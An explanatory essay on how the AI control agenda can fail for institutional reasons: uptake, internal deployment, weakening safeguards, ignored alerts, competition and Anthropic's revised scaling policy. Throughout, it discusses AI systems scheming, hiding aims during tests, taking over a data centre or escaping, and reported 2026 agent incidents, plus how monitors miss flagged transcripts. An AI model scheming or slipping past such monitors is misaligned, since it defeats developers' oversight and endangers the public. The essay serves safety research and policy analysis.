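# Non-technical failure modes of the AI control research agenda

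## What is the AI control agenda, and how can it fail even if its techniques work?

AI control is research on measures that keep an AI system from causing catastrophe even if the system is misaligned and tries to defeat them. A misaligned system has aims that its developer did not intend. (A developer here is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time.) Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims while working towards them. A schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is safe. Control researchers therefore assume that the system is scheming and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. A typical setup gives the system few permissions, uses other AI models to monitor its actions, and sends the most suspicious ones to a person.

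Alignment is the attempt to stop bad aims from arising in the first place. The distinction is older than the name "AI control": according to Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account of a control conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew it in 2014, when he separated shaping what an AI system wants from restricting what it can do. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, the organisation that introduced the control agenda, has a compact way of relating the two. Shlegeris (2024), in *AI Control*, a recorded talk, wrote the risk from scheming as a product:

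P(catastrophe and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming)

The last term is the chance of catastrophe given that the system is scheming. Control lowers this term, while alignment work lowers the chance of scheming in the first place. Shlegeris put the chance of scheming at 35% for AI systems able to replace the top human experts, which are the systems he thinks control can help with. He guessed that control would be useless for far more powerful ones. If control made catastrophe ten times less likely given scheming, the overall chance of catastrophe from scheming would also fall tenfold, even if alignment researchers had made no progress.

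Control is also attractive in practice because a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, can test whether a system is capable of beating a set of safeguards. It is much harder to find out whether the system wants to beat them.

### Why the agenda depends on institutions

The second factor in that product depends on both the AI model and what the company running it does every day, which makes control unusual among research agendas.

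Alignment research also depends on developers, because someone has to train the model using its methods. But a model that finished training with good aims would, roughly, keep them wherever it ran. A control measure sits outside the model and protects people only while the company keeps running it. Redwood Research made this point in the agenda's founding statement, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (January 2024), where it wrote that safety that rests on control "requires continued vigilance". Redwood also wanted each developer to test the models it actually has, under the procedures it actually intends to use, and noted that this takes strong support from inside the company.

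Shlegeris compared the result to the way large companies guard against spies among their own employees. A control team writes procedures that everyone else must follow, builds tools that are safe by default, and occasionally reviews a researcher's work before it goes in. These measures create compliance overhead, meaning extra work for staff who did not ask for them. He expected a tenfold cut in the risk from scheming to be about as annoying as being "pretty secure", which is very annoying but similar to things companies have done before.

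In early 2025, Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast, that people worried about AI had once pictured strict regulation and companies that would stop when things looked dangerous. Nobody would have wanted to rely on control in that world. Interest in control grew as they lowered their expectations and began planning for hurried companies with little to spend on safety. Control is therefore in large part a plan for developers that are not very careful, yet those same developers have to carry it out. Redwood's answer is to look for measures cheap enough that a half-interested company would still accept them. That may well be right, but it makes the company's behaviour part of the research problem.

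### Five conditions

For a control technique to reduce risk, five things have to be true:

1. The technique works.
2. The developer whose systems carry the risk takes it up.
3. It covers the risky uses, including internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, unreleased ones among them.
4. It stays on when it becomes costly.
5. Someone acts on its alarms.

Only the first condition is technical, and it is far from settled. The AI Security Institute's Control Red Team is a group inside the British government that attacks developers' monitoring systems to test them. In a 2026 job notice, it called the question of whether control measures would catch a capable model "largely untested". Redwood thought that where an evaluation of its own methods showed a less than 1% chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, the true figure was more like 5% to 20%, because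 the evaluation itself might be flawed. Even if the technique is sound, each of the other four conditions can still fail, as in the example of an invented haulage company with a fatigue alarm for its drivers.

**Uptake.** The company's directors read the trials and agree that the alarm prevents crashes, but never order one. Shlegeris sees AI companies similarly. He told 80,000 Hours that misalignment had looked like a really hard problem five years before, but he could now think of some 40 measures that would together deal with most of it, none of which seemed that hard. Over the same period, he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies had the time or appetite for. This is one man's impression, and he has spent years working on the measures he rates so highly. He suggested that the limit might arise when a chief executive who does not much like the safety team lets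 it do anything it wants, up to 5% of the budget. That ceiling is a safety budget, the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety.

It also matters which developers adopt control techniques. If a cautious company with modest models adopts all of them while the company with the most capable agents adopts none, the number of adopters rises but the risk hardly falls.

Control techniques can work and still fail to prevent harm if developers apply them only to the models they release to customers. Developers usually run their strongest models internally first, where the models can reach the code, the training of their successors and the computers. The risk can therefore begin before release, though people tend to picture it starting then. Shlegeris worries more about an AI system taking over the data centre it runs in than about one escaping to the internet, because an escaped system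 would have to start with almost no computing power. Redwood's 2024 statement accordingly asked developers to ensure control for internal use as well.

Internal use has since grown greatly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. They also report that a series of incidents in 2026, in which developers lost control of agents to a limited extent, all began in internal deployment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) surveyed the field and found that external assurance largely did not cover internal use before release. A developer could therefore have good measures on its public product, and be rated well by outsiders for them, while leaving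 its most dangerous use unprotected.

**Persistence.** Safeguards can weaken over time without anyone deciding against safety. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer with a coding agent. It describes a drift made of small, sensible steps. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, which accumulate, and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. The same pressures (productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust) drive all these steps, so the safeguards weaken together and one no longer makes up for another.

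Deleted rules are a particular problem for control. A rule against a rare catastrophe should almost never trigger, so a working rule and a useless one look the same to an engineer clearing out old alerts. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe anyone at work, so they have shown that this mechanism is plausible, but not that it is happening at any particular company.

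A developer adopts a measure when it turns the measure on in its real systems (uptake) and keeps it on (persistence). Publishing or promising a measure does not count as adoption.

**Response.** A monitor can work and still not prevent harm if its alerts go to someone who has too many to read and no power to act, like a safety manager who gets four hundred alarm emails a day and can't take a driver off the road. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The ratio may be less worrying than it sounds, because software filters and summarises the flags first and most of them are presumably harmless. But whether a person sees a harmful transcript depends almost entirely on the filter.

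Someone who notices a problem may still lack the authority to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed developers' published safety frameworks and found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment but none with the power to narrow it, though such a role may exist without being public. They also point out that a correct order to shut down an agent can come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's procedure was slow.

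This last condition matters more than it seems to, because the theory of control assumes it holds. Redwood recommends that evaluators count it as a success whenever the AI system gets caught, because it argues that a company with proof that its AI is scheming is far more likely to shut it down until it has a credible fix. That is a prediction about how managers will behave. If they see the evidence and keep running the system anyway, a technique can score well in every evaluation and still prevent nothing. Transformer's reporter left the conference with this doubt, expecting that companies could easily dismiss misbehaviour that was alarming but not catastrophic.

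### From the first papers to ControlConf 2026

The agenda is young. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris and two colleagues at Redwood released the first control paper in December 2023, and the founding statement followed a month later. The paper earned a talk at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Redwood Research's page *AI Control*. More papers with Redwood authors came out in late 2024. *Out of Control* (2025), a paper on alignment and formal control theory, cites two of them and an early sketch of a control safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

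The field then attracted more money and people. The first ControlConf, the field's conference, was held in London in early 2025, and its organisers wrote in *London ControlConf 2025* that many people were only beginning to explore the subject. That August, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) presented research topics for a fund of over £15 million for control and alignment work. Redwood and the research organisation FAR.AI held the second ControlConf in Berkeley on 18 and 19 April 2026. It drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described measures they were already using. According to FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), the field a year earlier had consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at Anthropic and UK AISI. In June 2026, Google DeepMind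 published its own control plan, which covers the agents in Google's AI research organisation, according to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026).

FAR.AI also reports a near-consensus among the keynote speakers that "most of the risk is not now". Several talks used the same timeline, with a one-in-four chance of AI systems that automate coding by mid-2028 and the same chance of superintelligence by mid-2029. If the speakers are right, the period control is mainly meant for has not begun, so its adoption is hard to judge today.

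One reason is the cost. Redwood thought in 2024 that controlling the models of that time would be cheap, and guessed that the cost would reach perhaps 10% of a company's resources once AI assistance had doubled the speed of its work. A developer that runs monitors while they are cheap might not spend that much with a rival close behind, and no developer has yet had to make that choice.

The behaviour that companies need to control will also change. OpenAI, which monitors its internal coding agents, has reported various kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Outsiders can therefore learn something from its record about how it handles sloppy or overeager agents, but much less about what it would do with a hostile one. The techniques may have to change too. Aryan Bhatt argued at the conference that many current ones will need to be replaced or heavily adapted if developers can no longer read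 a model's written reasoning. A company would then have to go through adoption again with different tools, probably in more of a hurry.

Inaction is just as hard to interpret. An outsider couldn't tell whether a developer with few control measures in 2026 was neglecting them or waiting, not unreasonably, until its models were dangerous enough to need them.

The incidents of 2026 help a little with this. Pistillo and colleagues class them as bounded, meaning serious but possible to contain, so they are compatible with the view that most of the risk lies ahead. They show whether anything was monitoring the agents involved under real conditions, and what the managers did when they found out. Some may also be warning shots, limited AI failures visible enough to change what companies or governments do. A developer's conduct in the months after such a failure is probably better evidence about the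 later, dangerous period than anything it does in a year without one.

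## Why would a company decline a safety measure that works?

Shlegeris lists 40 measures and thinks companies have the time or appetite for few of them, which implies that AI safety is limited by companies' willingness to adopt measures. If so, a researcher who invents another measure mostly adds to the backlog. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the opening talk at the 2026 control conference raised the same hypothesis, that the field has enough techniques but lacks developers willing to trade capability for safety.

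The claim is hard to check. Nobody has shown that the 40 measures would work against a capable schemer, so part of the shortage may still be technical. Some of the unwillingness may also be reasonable if the risk has fallen. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that misalignment risk looks plausibly lower than it did ten years ago, though he thinks a lot of that is luck. The claim is still plausible for cheap, ordinary measures, and Shlegeris has a simple model of how a developer chooses among them.

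### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2026) describes a developer that can make an AI deployment safer by making it less useful, but will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. The developer therefore adopts the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost, and stops when it reaches that limit.

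"Usefulness" can mean several things, such as the developer's speed. By that definition, a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the developer's staff and computers by 20% would. In control research, Shlegeris has instead defined safety as how well things go if the AI model is scheming, and usefulness as how well they go if it isn't. His argument works with either definition.

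Someone who wants more safety can work towards it in two ways. They can make safety techniques less burdensome or more effective, so that the same sacrifice achieves more, or they can get the developer to accept a larger sacrifice. That larger sacrifice can range from switching on a few more measures to declining to train or release a model whose risks the developer can't handle.

Suppose a developer can choose among three safety measures whose effects add up. Measure A reduces usefulness by 1% and the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. B reduces them by 2% and 5 points, and C by 4% and 6 points. (The numbers are invented.) If the developer will give up at most 3% of usefulness, its best choice is A and B, which together cut the risk by 9 points. The table shows its best choice as each lever changes.

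| Budget | Cost of C | Best affordable choice | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | A and B | 9 points |
| 3% | 2% | A and C | 10 points |
| 5% | 4% | A and C | 10 points |
| 5% | 2% | A, B and C | 15 points |

C cuts 6 points, but halving its cost gains only one because the developer has to drop B to make room for it. Raising the budget to 5% also gains one point. Doing both gains 6, so the two changes can be worth far more together than separately. A researcher who makes a technique cheaper may therefore see almost no benefit until somebody else enlarges the budget. Small budget increases may also have no effect, as raising the budget from 3% to 4% would gain nothing here.

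In practice, two monitors that catch the same behaviour don't provide twice the safety of one, and the resources needed for a given level of safety change as AI models improve. One reader of Redwood's post worried that better hacking by AI systems could cancel much of the benefit of control techniques that require few resources.

Shlegeris still thinks that a small number of people at AI companies could remove a fair amount of risk by putting cheap techniques in place. But he has become somewhat less keen on relying on this and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that years of practising thinking from the company's point of view have biased him towards asking what to do with weak influence, rather than how to change what companies do.

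### A rushed developer and an unconvinced one

Two different kinds of company can have the same small safety budget. Shlegeris calls one the "rushed reasonable developer". It shares all the aims and beliefs of someone worried about AI risk, but it is in a hurry for a reason that person would accept, such as a less careful competitor that is a year behind and would do worse if it caught up. The other company doesn't share those aims or beliefs, or gives them much less weight, and makes concessions only because someone can influence it.

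The rushed company already wants safety, so it will adopt a technique that takes less time or money as soon as one exists. Better evidence about dangers also helps it focus its precautions where the danger is greatest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said he would be surprised if developers could get the probability that their models are scheming below 5%. He thought a sensible developer might deploy the models anyway if its rivals were careless and had no plans to slow down. So even a company that fully believed in the risk could decline the safest option, leaving the model switched off.

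The model implies that making the company it describes more powerful also makes it safer. If an extra unit of progress matters less to a developer that already has a lot, a stronger developer will spend more of its lead on safety. Shlegeris accepts this but thinks the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. The argument also holds only if the company is as reasonable as the model assumes, and any other company that made it would be using it as an excuse to go faster.

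If an unconvinced company shares the values of people who care about the risk but thinks misalignment is unlikely, good evidence could change its mind. If it cares more about profits, or takes a different view of which country should lead in AI, the same evidence may not persuade it, and someone has to bargain with it, such as staff who could threaten to quit. The tradeoff model still works when the company accepts changes up to a fixed total burden and the people who care about the risk choose the changes. It fails when the pressure comes from people with other priorities, because the company will then do whatever satisfies them.

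Outsiders have trouble telling the two companies apart, because both decline expensive measures and can point to a rival as the reason.

### What competition does to the budget

Competition reduces safety budgets because a company that adopts a burdensome measure bears the whole burden, through slower work or lost customers, while everyone shares the lower risk of catastrophe. The company also loses market share to competitors that did nothing. It could therefore decline a measure even if all the companies would be better off adopting it together.

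Gan (2026) tried to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three identical developers race through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The share for safety is fixed at 5%, so a developer effectively chooses only its speed. The safety measure that developers decline in this model is therefore delay, not monitoring, and delay is one of the largest items in Shlegeris's safety budget.

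Delay helps in the model because safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stand to gain. If they avoid catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

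How much safety must one more month of delay provide before a developer accepts it? Call that month's benefit V, the amount by which it reduces hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe added up over the whole period. (For small amounts, a V of 1% is close to one percentage point of risk.) If all the developers slowed down together, they would accept the month whenever

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same rewards a month later. A developer deciding alone accepts the month only if

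V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. N multiplies r because a developer that speeds up endangers all N developers but counts only the danger to itself. The last term is the value of taking the prize from another developer. It disappears under a common rule because one of the developers wins the prize at any common speed.

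Gan sets r at 0.25% a month. With three developers, the racing threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5% for the prize, or about 8.3%. A developer deciding alone therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would if they decided together.

He then asks what happens if every developer must spend five times as much of its computing power on safety. The table gives the probability of catastrophe.

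| | 5% of computing power on safety | 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Developers follow a common speed rule | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The larger safety share does reduce risk, but by far less than coordination does, partly because the racing developers respond by speeding up, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The same thing happens when safety techniques improve. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but the developers speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If anything like this happens in reality, the first of Shlegeris's levers would lose some of its effect.

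There is little reason to trust the size of these effects. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. He also chose the strength of the contest so that the developers in his model would put half their computing power into capability research. He therefore assumes a fast race and calculates how much winning would have to matter to explain it, so his results are not evidence that real companies are racing. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the racing threshold is about 7 times the common one, down from 33 times. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

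Two features make the results look starker. The racing developers put a quarter of their computing power into safety and three quarters into research, leaving none for customers. They can do this only because sales during the race don't count in their payoff, and a company that needed the revenue would presumably speed up less. The common rule is also close to stopping research altogether, since it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches 18 months into 69. If the developers may delay by at most a year, the best common rule reduces the risk only to 47%.

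I would keep the direction and drop the decimals.

### What pushes the other way

Some safety measures also improve the product, so a company needs no safety budget for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI model decides whether each action is permitted, so the user no longer has to approve every command. *ControlConf 2026* lists it among the control-like systems that developers have shipped. It probably saves users a lot of annoyance, which is a strong reason to keep it on. But a company will tune such a feature until customers are happy, and it may then be too weak to stop a schemer.

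Concern for its reputation can also push a company to adopt a safety measure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, required stricter safeguards once its models might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that filters to block dangerous requests needed help from busy people across the company, who had to build them into the product, keep their costs down, handle complaints and decide on exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a public goal that it would have been embarrassed to miss.

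A public report on those safeguards also helped. When someone proposed weakening one, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky is an insider describing a policy he worked on, and he is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort they got. Still, his account describes a company doing something burdensome that it might otherwise have neglected.

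Legal liability would give a developer a reason to consider harm to others that it would otherwise ignore, because it would have to pay for that harm. Gan doesn't model liability, but one of his variations comes close to a perfect version of it. Developers still compete for the prize, but each counts in full the hazard that its own research adds, and risk falls from 75% to 33%. Actual liability would reduce risk much less, since no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company, or from a company whose assets are tiny compared with the harm. Liability is better suited to smaller accidents, and would help with control mainly where the same safeguards prevent both kinds of harm.

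Competition can raise safety standards. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, as it had hoped they would. This shows that rivals will copy a framework, at least while following it is not too burdensome.

### Anthropic's revised commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) drops that general promise, which might have become too hard to keep. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic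 says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make the same case, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise applies when the race is close and some rivals are careless, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

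Anthropic's main reason is the one a rushed reasonable developer would give. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

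Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. Its capability thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. That left it with a weak case for asking others to act, at a time when governments cared more about economic growth and competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged may also be impossible for one company. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". More willingness inside Anthropic would not make that security possible, so the claim that only willingness is scarce is wrong for the most demanding safeguards.

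Karnofsky emphasizes a different reason for the change. He says he had pushed for it for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws in the old policy. Under that policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but a penalty that large gives the people assessing the risk a motive to find less of it. He would rather get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which is the same tradeoff Shlegeris describes.

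In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, whereas publishing a report that discloses high risk and justifies going ahead will draw less. They also point out that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself. If the problem really is one of collective action, they say, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

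Williams and Freund still view the change fairly favourably overall. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The company also kept every safeguard it already had. In their account, Anthropic used to promise a high level of future protection and reserve the right to lower it if rivals did less, whereas it now promises a lower level and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that nobody will follow, though they understand why people who had believed the old promise now trust the company less.

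People disagree about whether a pause by one company alone would have helped. In Gan's model, when one developer slows almost to a halt, its two rivals also slow down somewhat, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large gain, though only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. But the developers in his model are all equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main fear, that the least careful company would end up in front. Karnofsky thought in February that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on who is in second place and how they would respond, and neither a fixed promise nor a model with identical developers can settle that. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

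Anthropic's new policy moves the demanding security standard against state hackers to its recommendations for the whole industry, but keeps monitoring of the company's own AI systems among the company's plans. Once its models can greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic intends to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This is a public goal that the company can revise. Still, the tradeoff model would predict that the cheaper measure remains a plan while the more expensive one becomes a recommendation.

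The policy also gives researchers a reason to reduce the cost of safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

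## How much can a few safety staff change from inside a company?

A company that doesn't take misalignment seriously may still employ a few people who do, and they can sometimes put a safety measure in place without first convincing their managers. In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers what such a group could achieve. Many of the essay's ideas came from conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood. Several people who had worked at AI companies disputed the essay in the comments.

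The essay begins with four regimes, which differ in how much a developer is willing and able to do about misalignment.

- In the safety case regime, the developer is so cautious that AI would pose minimal risk if every developer behaved the same way. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean a less than 1% chance that the company's AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a system tries pretty hard to defeat the safety measures.
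- The rushed reasonable developer, familiar from the tradeoff model, is in too much of a hurry to implement measures carefully or to err on the side of caution.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the people deploying AI consider defeat by their enemy as bad as an AI takeover. The enemy might be a hostile country or AI systems themselves. Shlegeris thinks people in this position should take much bigger risks with their own AI.

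Shlegeris doubts that competition will let developers meet the safety case standard. He wrote in 2026 that he expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year.

The ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. The company talks about AI risk in general terms but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously. Like many startups, it lets staff work on what they want, so the ten have a fair amount of freedom. But they have very little political capital. All they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

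Shlegeris finds this scenario "scarily plausible". The company with the most capable AI might be this careless, or several companies might be roughly level, in which case at least some of them very likely would be. He thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. One commenter cautioned against planning only for the most likely future, because a plan that works in a minority of futures may achieve enough in them to be the best choice.

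### How much computing power would they get?

The group could collect evidence of the risk, implement safety measures, or do alignment research aimed at a model that people could reasonably defer to. Shlegeris concentrates on safety measures, which have to use little computing power because the group won't have much. He sometimes imagines it having 3% of the company's total.

Greenblatt reasoned that if the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them, so 1% of the computing power is a natural starting point. He had argued for more because managers would often have other reasons to say yes. For example, they might want someone to monitor internal use of AI anyway, or to train a model that gives good forecasts and advice.

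Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, also started at 1%. He lowered his estimate because a safety team needs less computing power than a team building more capable models, and because the company presumably values the safety team's work less, since otherwise other researchers there would already be doing it. He guessed 0.3%, rising to about 1% if the ten were unusually well chosen.

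Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The commenter thought 3% of a company's computing power was probably more than that. The pledge was for a fixed amount, and AI companies grow quickly. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total.

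OpenAI didn't keep the promise. The commenter says it "promised and then yanked" the computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. This is only one team at one company, but it supports Shah's lower figure. A public pledge didn't secure the computing power for a prominent team, so ten employees whom the company merely tolerates should probably expect less.

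The difference between 0.3% and 1% of a company's computing power matters more for some safety work than for other work, though Shah didn't think the disagreement mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI agents use half of a company's computing power, and having another AI model read everything they do takes 1% as much computing power as running them. Reading all of it would then take 0.5% of the company's computing power. A group with 1% could do that and have half its share left, while a group with 0.3% could read only 60% of the output, even if it did nothing else.

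### Can a measure leave everyone else's work alone?

The group's measures also need low compliance overhead. If a technique makes someone else's work harder, Shlegeris expects the company to roll it back.

Suppose the ten safety staff want a person to approve each agent's access to sensitive code, and 200 engineers each lose ten minutes a day waiting. That adds up to about 33 hours a day, or the time of roughly four full-time employees. The company could afford four employees, but 200 people now have a daily reason to complain about the safety team. If the ten instead read the agents' records overnight, the work could take just as many hours, but nobody else would notice until they found something.

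The overhead of a safety technique depends on who does the extra work as well as how much there is. A small safety team can use complicated techniques if the complexity stays within the team, but anything that affects other people's work has to be very simple. Shlegeris says this made him more excited about control research, because he thinks a single team can handle the complexity of many control techniques, though not all.

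Shah's biggest objection was to this part of the scenario. In a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that can be done without making someone's work harder. Even asking colleagues for information makes work for them. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated companies' production systems are and how many constraints the people running them face. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers get a system barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

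Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies. He added that the ten would mostly be working on internal deployment, where there are fewer customers and legal requirements to worry about.

Shah then edited his comment to allow one exception. He could imagine the group monitoring internal deployments asynchronously, meaning it would review what AI systems had done without making them wait for permission. This would still make some work harder, but probably not much. The group could also combine this monitoring with analysis the company wanted, such as finding where its agents waste time. Another reader suggested measures that improve the main product, for example by catching users' attempts to get around its restrictions.

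The two men ended up agreeing more than the phrase "approximately zero" suggests. Both think at least one important control measure might survive in a company that doesn't much care about it. OpenAI and Anthropic now both monitor agents that they use internally, which fits this view. But both have far more than ten people who care about safety, so they don't show that a small, barely tolerated group could have done the same. Delayed review is the easiest measure to introduce, but it leaves a serious gap because it can't stop an action that does its damage before anyone looks.

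Shah also thought that a really well-selected group of ten might get something done, but that ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considers atypical among AI safety people, though not totally absent. The number of safety staff at a company is a poor guide to what they can get done if only a few of them know how to get a change through a busy engineering team.

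### What could shut them out?

One reply said the group could struggle even with measures that need few resources. For example, the company might restrict information between teams, as some reportedly already do to an extent. The safety staff then couldn't review a risky project and would have to persuade someone on each team to do it for them. Shah thought this could happen without anyone intending it. In his view, information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, and companies have to work to improve it. He would bet that more staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree with him than disagree.

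Managers may also stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if they conclude that such people keep causing trouble. Safety staff therefore take a risk whenever they fight for a measure, because they could lose future colleagues as well as the argument. They could avoid this risk by never fighting for anything, but then they may not achieve much.

The third possibility is a secret project within the company. If AI systems can do most of the work, a few trusted people could build much more capable AI without telling anyone. Managers might do this because they fear leaks or want to seize power. The ten could then be running good safeguards on every system they knew about while the most dangerous one ran somewhere else.

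Nothing in the comments shows that a developer has done this, but the conditions for it are becoming easier to meet. Anthropic already has many agents at work internally, which suggests that a small group might be able to direct a lot of work. Safety staff could lose or gain influence as a result. Most of them would lose access, but if even one member of the small core was worried about misalignment, that person would be extremely hard to replace.

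### Should worried employees stay or leave?

If ten safety staff are much better than none, someone who resigns from a small group removes a large part of the company's protection. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks many people will try to implement reasonable measures, so one more adds much less. Someone might still work there because it is a good place to do safety research that other companies can use.

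Shlegeris has talked to many of the people who left leading AI companies partly because they thought their employer was insufficiently cautious. He says most of them found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He wouldn't usually describe them as leaving in protest, and most haven't directly criticised the companies since.

Other commenters disagreed about why staff had left OpenAI. One thought that only one or two people had quit to protest against safety policies, and that none of them had considered staying a viable option. Another counted around six who criticised the company's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving, some more explicitly than others. Commenters also disagreed about whether particular leavers had mentioned safety policies at all, or had instead said that they wanted independence or no longer trusted the company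 to behave responsibly.

One of the people who had left OpenAI then joined the discussion and said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his decision, while bad safety policies were not. He wanted OpenAI to improve its security, but if that had been his reason for leaving, he would first have found out what security it had and raised specific objections internally. He also thought it was hard to know which safety policies a company should adopt at that stage. He called many of the policies that safety people had pushed for, including some he had pushed for himself, "mostly kayfabe" (a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence), meaning that they were valuable as costly signals of commitment but did little to reduce risk directly.

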